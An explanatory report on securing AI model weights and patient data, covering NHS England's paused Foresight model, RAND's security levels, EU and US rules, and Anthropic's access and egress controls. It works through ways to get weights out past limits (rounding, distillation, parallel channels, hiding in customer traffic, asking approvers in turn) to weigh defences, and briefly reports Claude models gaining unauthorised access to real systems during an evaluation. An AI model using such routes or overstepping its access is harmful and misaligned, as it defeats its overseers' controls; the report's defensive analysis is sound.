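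Foresight was trained on about 41 medical events for every weight, so it can't have memorised them all, but any it did memorise could leak. An attacker who knew part of someone's history could enter it and ask the model to continue. For most people, the model would produce a reasonable guess based on similar patients. But if a patient had an unusual record that the model had memorised, it might output their real history, including a diagnosis the attacker didn't know about.

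Removing names offers limited protection because histories are so distinctive. Suppose an attacker knows someone's sex, year of birth and the three months in which they went into hospital. With 80 possible birth years and 62 months of data, the number of combinations is

2 × 80 × (62 × 61 × 60 ÷ 6) ≈ 6 million.

If 3 million people each had exactly three such months, the average would be one person for every two combinations. Real admissions aren't spread evenly, but many people would still be the only match. ZME Science reported that Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged that nobody could be completely certain of preventing a person from being identified in such rich data. DESIblitz, citing *New Scientist*, reported that the researchers had not yet tested whether Foresight memorised records.

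Output checking can't settle the matter either, because a checker can spot a risky number in a table of 40 but can't tell by reading 243 million weights whether they reveal a patient's data. Tests for memorisation help, though they can only show that particular attacks failed. NHS England took the safer course of treating the weights like patient records, and required both the model and the data to stay inside. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, also recommended keeping such models under strict NHS control.

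Keeping the only copies inside also makes mistakes easier to correct. To remove one person's record from Foresight, the team could delete it from the training data and retrain the model, which would take about four days. Removing it from the trained model without retraining would be very hard, and ZME Science says it is impossible. If the weights had leaked, retraining would not change the leaked copies.

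In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential argues that researchers should test models inside the secure environment and release only their findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug, which others can then check and dispute. This works well for science but less well for a tool meant to warn doctors about individual patients, because doctors need the predictions themselves. NHS England could let hospitals submit a patient's history and receive a risk estimate, with a cap on queries. Some memorised facts might still leak, but slowly and with a record of who asked.

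### What the doctors objected to

The researchers announced Foresight in early May 2025. On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

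The doctors said that GPs had supplied the records for Covid research and had not known that anyone was training an AI model on them. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, so they may have to answer for a use they didn't know about. Nobody had stolen anything, and the doctors didn't allege that the environment was insecure. These two bodies and medConfidential had all supported OpenSAFELY in writing, so it is hard to dismiss them as opponents of research on patient data.

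The researchers defended Foresight as a Covid project. According to Ellershaw's slides, the data was available only for Covid-related research, and the planned tests covered the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic. But "indirect effects" can include almost any illness, and the tests covered about 1,500 diseases. The first aim on the slides was to show that the NHS could train AI models on national data, and the second was to predict Covid outcomes. Doctors who had agreed to share records in an emergency could reasonably feel that this was not what they had agreed to.

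A secure environment can control where data goes, but someone still has to decide how people may use the data there. OpenSAFELY's public log would probably have made the disagreement public earlier, because outsiders could have seen the training code when it first ran.

### After the pause

Most of what is publicly known about the aftermath comes from medConfidential, which complained to the regulator about Foresight in July 2025 and is strongly hostile to the project. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, it reports that the Commissioner held NHS England responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute that had arranged the researchers' access. It says the Commissioner accepted this was a Covid project but found that the researchers hadn't followed NHS England's rules. Those two findings are hard to weigh without the Commissioner's report, which does not seem to be public.

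The researchers posted a paper about Foresight in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions and measured their accuracy before the pause, but had not yet asked to export the results. medConfidential takes this as proof that the claims at the launch had no evidence behind them. It is fairer to say that the team had some evidence, but nobody outside could check it. The pause meant that four days of computing and a much longer period of preparation produced no published accuracy figures.

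By November 2026 the project was still on hold, although medConfidential says a new government direction that year allowed wider use of the GP records collected for Covid. The delay has seriously set back the researchers, but NHS England was able to stop all use of the model by closing access to one system.

### The people who still have access

Both systems stop researchers from taking records away, but people still have to run the machines. Staff at TPP and Optum could reach GP records before OpenSAFELY existed, and some of them still can. OpenSAFELY doesn't create another full copy that could be stolen, but it adds software that runs beside the records and engineers who maintain it. If one of those engineers, or someone with a stolen login, added a harmful update, it would run where the real data is, much as the malicious version of LiteLLM ran on machines that held passwords.

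The public log lists only code that researchers submit through the platform, so it may not show an administrator querying the database directly. The data centres need separate logs of what administrators do, as a training cluster does.

NHS England says that Amazon and Databricks could not see Foresight's data, weights or outputs. But medConfidential alleges that Health Data Research UK's projects inside the environment could all access the same pool of data. If so, a researcher studying strokes could have opened records that only a cancer project needed. If each project could access only the data selected for it, a team that had left something out would have to make a new request, which might take months at the pace of approvals in 2026. A quick route for small additions to approved projects would make this stricter rule much easier to work under.

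## RAND's security levels and the laws on protecting weights

Keeping a model inside one guarded system, as NHS England did with Foresight, protects it only from people whom that system can keep out. A system that stops a curious employee may not stop a foreign intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes and proposed a security level for each class. Companies, their critics and the drafters of European guidance now use the report as a common reference.

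### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND groups the routes into nine categories. Four cover what most people call hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance through a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers; eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and recruiting or coercing staff. The methods range from using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a computer to sending armed soldiers into data centres, as Myanmar's army did on the day of its 2021 coup.

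A strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a weak one in another. A company that has fixed every known flaw in its software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND defines each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Largest operation in that class | Main access measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Permissions by role, a second login factor, a log of who opened the weights |
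| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | Caps on the number of people, temporary permissions, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a day's wait before changes to the interface |
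| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A fully isolated network or sealed devices, and nobody working alone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND puts insiders and criminal gangs in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

### People, copies and insiders

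At SL1, a company gives access to the groups of staff who need it, and at SL2 that can still mean the whole development team. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. None of these permissions is permanent. SL4 and SL5 don't lower these numbers, but they make it harder to act alone. At SL4, one or two people cannot physically reach the machines without further approval, and at SL5 another authorised person must always be present.

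The interface to the weights matters as much as the number of people who can use it. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time, which a program could call repeatedly until it had the whole file.

For researchers who need to run their own code, RAND suggests a quota of perhaps 1 gigabyte of output a month. Suppose a model takes up a terabyte at 16 bits per weight. A thief could round the weights to four bits, which leaves 250 gigabytes and a model that still works fairly well. At 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher would need 250 months, or almost 21 years, to get it out. A thief who controlled 50 accounts, the number in RAND's example, would need

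250 ÷ 50 = 5 months.

RAND also suggests capping total output at 1% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, the cap would be 10 gigabytes, less than one researcher's yearly quota. The cap and the quota are only examples, but a company that adopted both would have almost no output left for research.

The rules on copies also tighten with each level. At SL1, most copies sit in a cloud provider's data centre. SL2 bans them from laptops. Researchers may still make untracked copies on the company's servers, as long as every copy meets the same security rules and the company either blocks or finds any that don't. From SL3 on, staff can't make their own copies. The company keeps a few copies in places it manages centrally, and each new one needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Mistral's practice of giving early customers a model to run themselves would not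 have met this standard. SL4 requires the weights to be kept on physically separate machines. At SL5, they stay offline or inside a sealed device that can run the model but can't output its weights.

Backups pull the other way. RAND's guide for developers recommends backing up weights regularly, and every backup is one more copy to guard.

RAND's first two security levels include few measures against insiders. At SL1 new staff get basic security training, and at SL2 the company also tests them with fake phishing emails. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop a dishonest employee, and warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the company checks every employee's background, screens people with access to the weights every six months, tells staff that it monitors what they do with the weights, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense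 Department study of employees convicted of taking material. In almost 40% of those cases, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China was similarly well placed to notice a problem.

At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme similar to the US one for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well such tests predict behaviour, but says at least some deter misconduct. Because a state may threaten people it can't bribe, SL5 adds physical protection, such as security guards, for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material.

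### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND lists 32 interviews when describing its method but gives the number as 31 in its conclusion. Of the 32 people listed, 14 worked at leading AI companies, six in national security and six in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

For each route, RAND looked for a real attack that had used it. It also kept a few routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, or that several said they knew from unpublished cases. The experts then estimated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding in one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND converted their estimates into scores from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (above 80%). Bribing or persuading an employee scored 4 for criminals and insiders. Planting a job candidate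 scored 1 for them, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1. This means that an attack with a 10% chance of success can count as infeasible. If ten criminal groups each try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds that one will succeed. A company with many likely attackers may therefore need some defences from a higher level than the one meant to stop the most capable of them.

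The scores are a reasonable guide to which attacks to worry about. They can't show how often a company at SL3 would lose its weights, because nobody has compared thefts at companies at different levels. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a rough centre of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states. RAND suspects that its scores are too low because states' best operations may never come to light.

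The mix of interviewees may also have affected the results. Staff at AI companies know best what a control would do to their work, but they also have an interest in keeping security requirements modest. The report doesn't break down opinions by employer, so readers can't tell whether the mix made a difference.

### What the higher levels cost

Some of RAND's requirements give an idea of the cost of its security levels, though RAND puts no price on any of them. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, which means 200 people at a company of 4,000. At SL4 the security team can veto even commercially important product decisions.

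Researchers would notice the change at SL3, which requires a security review before any sensitive action. RAND concedes that this may cause significant delay. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals reads the weights directly, so it doesn't qualify for any of the approved interfaces. Someone would have to rewrite the software or move the work to an isolated room.

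At SL4, each change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. An engineer who needs five attempts to fix a fault, each depending on the last, would wait at least five days. RAND also expects popular machine learning platforms to fail the software review at this level because they rely on so much outside code. At SL5, staff can't connect an outside device to repair a broken system, even if that is the only quick fix.

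Some of what SL5 requires did not exist when RAND wrote its report in 2024. SL5 calls for a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a large model without letting anyone extract the weights, and RAND knew of no working version. It expected training to take place on an isolated network, and left open whether the devices should also synchronise weights between chips during training. RAND said that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies. Because some of the work may take years, it advised companies that expect to need a high security level soon to start the slowest parts early, at the same time as the basic measures.

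### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way between machines. But a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine can then read its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using a protected processor that decrypts the weights only in memory that administrators can't read, and only after it has sent the developer a signed report showing that it is running an approved program. Such a processor would let a developer place an encrypted model on a customer's machines.

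An administrator at a cloud company could then switch the machine off but not copy the model. RAND places the technique at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was an important next step, but they considered it immature. In mid-2024, the versions for graphics processors, which run most large models, did not protect against physical attacks.

Protected hardware in general remains vulnerable to physical attack. Someone with physical access to a chip can fire a laser at a transistor or disturb the chip's clock or voltage so that it skips an instruction, possibly the one that checks permission. Attackers can also learn something about the data inside a processor without breaking into it, by measuring how long its operations take, how much power it draws or what radio signals it gives off.

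The processor will also run any program the developer approved, including one with a flaw that lets a user read the weights. The developer has to trust the chip's maker too, since a thief with the maker's signing keys could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one.

Confidential computing suits a finished model better than research. A company might approve a new version of its public service once a week. A researcher who edits her code 20 times a day would need 20 approvals, or a general permission so broad that it would defeat the purpose. Confidential computing also prevents her from inspecting the memory of a program that has stopped working, often the first thing she would want to do.

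### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about models that companies use internally, rates the leading developers at roughly SL3. The rating is an informed opinion, since the essay doesn't go through RAND's measures one by one.

The companies' own documents, as the essay describes them, partly support it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says the company allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this through the network, while SL4 requires doing it through the hardware. Its published roadmap shows that it is still some way from the security it wants to reach within about a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises extra safeguards during development for models at or near its "Critical" level of capability, but according to the essay the details are vague or missing.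 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but does not commit the company to providing it.

Other evidence suggests lower levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies' levels are not public and, without naming a company, that researchers sometimes still keep weights on laptops. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, a company that allows this falls short of SL2, however good its other defences are.

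The essay also cites several mistakes at Anthropic in spring 2026. Besides the unauthorised access to Mythos, a badly configured publishing system revealed the model's existence early, and the company accidentally published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights, so they provide little evidence of how well Anthropic guards them. But they show that a company with some SL4 measures can still make mistakes that SL1 and SL2 measures should catch.

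The leading companies are therefore probably aiming for "roughly SL3", though what outsiders can confirm probably falls short of that. A company could settle part of the question, without helping thieves much, by publishing how many people can run their own code on its weights, how many can read them directly and how many can copy them.

### Whether to defend against states

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should move towards SL4 now, mainly because a stolen model has become much more dangerous. It reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A state that stole a model as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos could use it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The essay also says a similar jump in biological capabilities is plausible within six to twelve months, and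 defences against disease take longer to build than software fixes.

The essay proposes that companies list the models they use internally and give stronger protection to those that pose more risk than their best public model, rather than apply SL4 to everything at once. Some of these riskier models have had their safeguards removed for testing, and others were deliberately trained to behave badly so that researchers can study the behaviour. Few people use them, which limits the burden of protecting them. But many of those users are safety researchers, who would be among the first to face delays from the added security.

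The experts RAND interviewed held views that ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If SL3 is enough, SL4 wastes a lot of researchers' time, and if no system can seriously hinder such an operation, SL5 does. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would do most to slow work and change a company's culture.

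If only one company accepts SL4, it may fall behind a competitor that is easier to rob, and a thief can steal from that competitor instead. The essay recommends joint commitments, which would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a company may quietly fall short. A state that can't get the weights may also go after a company's methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed separate levels for protecting those.

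The doubts about SL5 are stronger than those about SL4. An imperfect defence can still be useful. If stealing a model would take a state a year and $10 million, and the model would be out of date by then, the state may decide not to try. But a model that can help make a weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear. Protecting a few risky models first seems sensible, because it limits the delay to a small group and would show how bad the delay is before it affects the whole company. Buildings and special hardware are harder to test on a small scale, and a company that waits for certainty may need them years before they are ready.

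### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these obligations.

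A company that signs the code must name the attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. That is close to the class of attacker at SL3. The company must then:

- keep a register of every device and place that holds its unreleased weights, and raise an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and use confidential computing "as appropriate";
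- allow only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months;
- limit how many people can reach the weights without a protective interface, and use methods such as caps on output;
- check the background of employees and contractors who could get read or write access;
- look for signs of tampering in its training data.

Unlike RAND, the code sets no maximum number of people with access. A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, as long as it explains why. This helps when a measure doesn't fit a company's systems, but it makes companies hard to compare. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders and calls for isolating them so that they can't copy themselves out.

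Each company must describe its defences in a report to the EU's AI Office, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In December 2026 the Commission can therefore demand information about a new model's security. A company that hasn't signed the code may show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

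### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as summarized by Mayer Brown (2025). This wording covers both sabotage and theft. The developer must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

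SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could meet the duty to publish by honestly describing weak protection. The description is binding, however, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This may encourage cautious lawyers to promise less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed plan of the defences would help a thief, but the redactions leave outsiders with little to check.

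Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so this part of the law would not require a report if someone copied a model but hadn't yet used it. The Act also protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents when they report safety problems, which may help if a company ignores its own access rules. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices weights on a colleague's laptop, might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

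New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers only large developers of the most advanced models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while it was still a bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about theft. It required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, and to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft clearly raised the risk of serious harm. Hochul and the legislature then agreed amendments that kept the 72-hour deadline but brought the Act much closer to California's law. As in California, a developer may therefore have nothing to report until a theft hurts someone.

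The rules in Europe, California and New York mostly have companies describe their own defences. The EU code calls for outside security reviews only if a company lacks the expertise to do them itself. In a later study, RAND sketched three stricter arrangements: a regulator that enforces standards on high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry body that certifies companies. It also sketched a looser one, in which companies regulate themselves with more information and technical help from government. Federal authorisation is probably the easiest to start, because agencies can already set terms for what they buy, but it wouldn't cover developers that don't want to sell to them.

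## Anthropic: limits on outgoing data and approval by two people

In May 2025, before any of these laws applied to it, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model and announced new protections for the model's weights. Staff who need the weights must get a second person's approval, and a limit on outgoing data slows any attempt to copy them.

The protections follow from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The safeguards get stricter as models become more capable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 before determining whether the model was that capable, partly to practise with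 the protections before it had to rely on them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls but describes only a few in detail. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% that RAND asks for at SL3.

### How staff get access to the weights

As far as Anthropic has published the procedure, an employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

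1. She proves her identity with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time she asks.
4. The access lasts for a limited period and then ends automatically.

This combines two-party authorisation with just-in-time access. A thief with an employee's password would also need her key and a colleague's agreement. Because few people have access at any moment, the security team has fewer sessions to watch.

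Anthropic has not said who can approve a request, how long access lasts or how often approvers refuse. Those details largely determine how well the rule works. Suppose each approver, used to honest requests, lets through one dubious request in ten. If the system chooses the approver, a thief has a 10% chance. If the thief can ask five colleagues in turn until one agrees, the chance is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

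A thief who knows which colleague is careless would be even more likely to get approval. The company can prevent this by assigning approvers itself and alerting the security team to every refusal, which would rarely inconvenience honest staff.

The delay depends on how often people need direct access to the weights. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it would give researchers easy-to-use tools that don't require such access. If those tools are good, most researchers will rarely need to request it. An engineer repairing a failed run at night may still have to wake an approver, unless the company keeps one on duty.

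The rule doesn't cover people who only use a model. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's access to Mythos.

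### Approved programs and reviewed code

Anthropic's staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Everything else is blocked by default, including new malware that traditional antivirus software may not recognise, but also harmless tools that engineers have just found. Anthropic claims only that the list, together with its monitoring software, stops less sophisticated malware.

One likely gap is code that runs inside an approved program. If Python is on the list, it will normally run any script an engineer gives it, including one that loads a library with hidden malicious code. The poisoned version of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach was a Python library, so such a list might not have stopped it. Anthropic also checks the outside packages it uses, which is a better defence against that attack.

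Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in the repositories that hold weights and security systems. Some changes need extra reviewers, every change carries a cryptographic signature, and specific teams are responsible for the most critical files. Without such rules, an engineer who wanted the weights could try to weaken the program that enforces two-party authorisation.

Claude helps review routine changes, especially small updates to code that people have already approved. Anthropic says the new rules have not significantly slowed its engineers, though it gives no figures. Repeat reviews are a sensible place to save time, but an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add one malicious line as a "minor update". The AI reviewer should therefore send any change that affects access back to a person.

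### How long a theft takes

Anthropic considers its egress limit the most unusual of the new controls. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, each of which is eight bits. One terabyte of weights is therefore 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it out takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes

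8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief could finish in an evening at the higher speed, but at the lower speed would have to go unnoticed for three months, during which the security team could cut the connection. Anthropic hasn't published its actual limits. In 2025 it called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

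Limits on outgoing data give less protection to small files, such as the documents Linwei Ding took from Google. Even at 1 megabit per second, sending out ten megabytes (80 million bits) takes 80 seconds, and sending out a dataset of 100,000 graded answers at two kilobytes each takes under half an hour.

Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier model security* called for protecting the research behind advanced models as well as the weights. In October 2024, the company planned to introduce several clearance levels for staff and separate compartments for different types of asset. It planned to restrict training techniques, among other things, and to search its offices regularly for listening devices. Similar searches at OpenAI might have found the recorder there sooner.

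### Compression, extra channels and ordinary traffic

A thief can shorten the 93 days by shrinking the file or by using several routes out at once:

time = file size in bits ÷ (compression × number of channels × speed of each)

Ordinary compression may shrink the weights by only about a third, because they look fairly random. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four cuts the transfer to 23 days. A patient thief with access to spare chips could shorten it further by training a small model on the large one's answers and stealing that instead. A model with ten billion weights at four bits each takes up 5 gigabytes and would take about 11 hours to transfer. It would be much weaker, though perhaps still useful.

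The company has to cap the total data leaving the protected network. If the limit applies separately to each machine, a thief who controls 100 machines can send out the full terabyte in 22 hours.

The benefit of the delay depends on how closely the security team monitors for theft. The last column of the table assumes that the team has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day.

| What the thief sends | Time | Chance of detection before the end |
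|---|---|---|
| One terabyte at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.5% |
| One terabyte at 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 99% |
| The same weights rounded to four bits, at 1 megabit per second | 23 days | 69% |
| The rounded weights over four such channels | 5.8 days | 26% |
| Ten megabytes of documents at 1 megabit per second | 80 seconds | Almost none |

The 5% is invented, and the top row is probably too pessimistic because a real team would notice a sudden fast transfer more easily than a slow one. But the table shows how much a strong limit weakens when a thief combines two fairly simple tricks. Software that detects unusual traffic within an hour would improve every row except the last.

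Legitimate traffic makes detection harder. Suppose a popular AI service sends its customers 10 million tokens a second, at four bytes each. That is 320 megabits per second, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would shut the service down. A thief who added 1% to this traffic could send out the rounded weights in about a week, and ordinary changes in customer demand would easily hide the increase. It helps to route all output from the machines that answer customers through a gateway that passes only replies to real requests. Training machines have much less reason to send data outside, so a low cap suits them better.

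Anthropic also has to move weights itself. It can't wait 93 days to copy a new model to the data centres that will run it, so it presumably has faster approved routes, and a thief would look for those first. In 2025 Anthropic said that one of its next tasks was to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

The limit slows researchers down when they move large files out of the protected network. At 1 megabit per second, a one-gigabyte log from a failed run takes 2.2 hours to transfer. If the company provides good analysis tools inside the network, researchers rarely need to move the log. Anthropic says that setting the limits also forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect attacks. This seems to be a considerable benefit even while the limits are too loose to stop a theft.

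### The security drive of 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic put security ahead of most other work, including research where necessary. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and that the company's older access controls were no longer adequate for its own use of AI agents.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The two-party rule of 2025 covered employees who needed the weights, but evidently some accounts still had permanent access to the machines that held them. A person can't easily approve each model load by an automated account, so engineers have to work out which permissions the account needs.

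The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, except to approved destinations, much as OpenAI had done with some of its systems. Unlike a limit on transfer speed, this can stop small files too. It is less effective if the approved destinations include a popular storage service where the thief has an account, as Ding did on Google's cloud.

For the drive, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers stopped training models to work on safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent ten weeks on it, they put in 1,500 weeks of work, or about 30 person-years, not counting the researchers' time or the delay to products. Much of this was a one-off, though, whereas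 a slow approval process takes up time every year.

The drive did not cover the outside organisations that test Anthropic's models. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An evaluator's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The traffic block on Anthropic's clusters did not apply because the tests ran elsewhere. Anthropic now asks evaluators who test models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check the setup before every test, and store access keys outside the test environment. These checks add some work before each test but are unlikely to cause long delays.

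### Basic and sophisticated insiders

ASL-3 is supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, but it doesn't cover every attacker. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic, and it divides insiders according to their access:

- **Basic insiders** have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 covers them.
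- **Sophisticated insiders** have permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not cover them.

The terms "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because they describe an insider's access, not skill. An unskilled engineer who can request four hours with the weights is "sophisticated", while an expert hacker in the finance department is "basic". The policy also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised, whatever their access.

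Anthropic adopted this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it launched Opus 4. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change looks larger than the minor footnote revision Anthropic described, because the footnote now excludes everyone who can ask for the weights, whether or not a state is involved. How much larger depends on how many people can ask, a number Anthropic hasn't published.

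Critics objected that organised criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineer may not be able to stop a gang that controls the engineer's laptop. The security key and the second approver do make the theft harder for the gang than for the engineer, since the gang has to deceive a colleague who knows her. Critics also pointed out that employees can judge security by asking how they would steal the weights. Under the new wording, an engineer who finds an easy way has not necessarily found a breach of the policy.

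According to one critic, Anthropic reasoned that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs using a model to build weapons. The reasoning has some merit, since few amateurs could steal a model themselves. But an insider could steal a model and publish it, and amateurs could then download it, as they did with LLaMA.

Anthropic still takes some precautions against the people covered by the exclusion. Two-party authorisation applies mainly to staff who can request the weights, and the company said in 2025 that it would improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders, though it didn't promise that those defences would be good enough.

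Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which added a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models. Anthropic's summaries of that version and its three later updates, the latest in May 2026, do not mention the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An April 2026 update lets the trust that oversees Anthropic request an outside review of the risk reports, which could help if the reviewers examine who can access the weights.

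### The dispute over cloud providers

In late 2025, a critic argued in an online debate that Anthropic was probably already failing its own standard. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy commits Anthropic to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are on machines there.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could give an espionage team access to the machines and help it avoid supervision.
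4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these particular companies.

The critic thought an attempted theft unlikely, at around 6% within a year. Google has an obvious use for a rival's weights, but stealing them would be a crime, and customers would have good reason to leave a cloud provider that stole from one of them. The critic complained that a safety policy means little if the company doesn't follow it, but did not accuse Anthropic of recklessness.

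A member of Anthropic's security leadership replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud. Another employee argued that the May 2025 change had excluded this threat from the standard, because "insider" can include people at partner companies. The critic objected that most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people and estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

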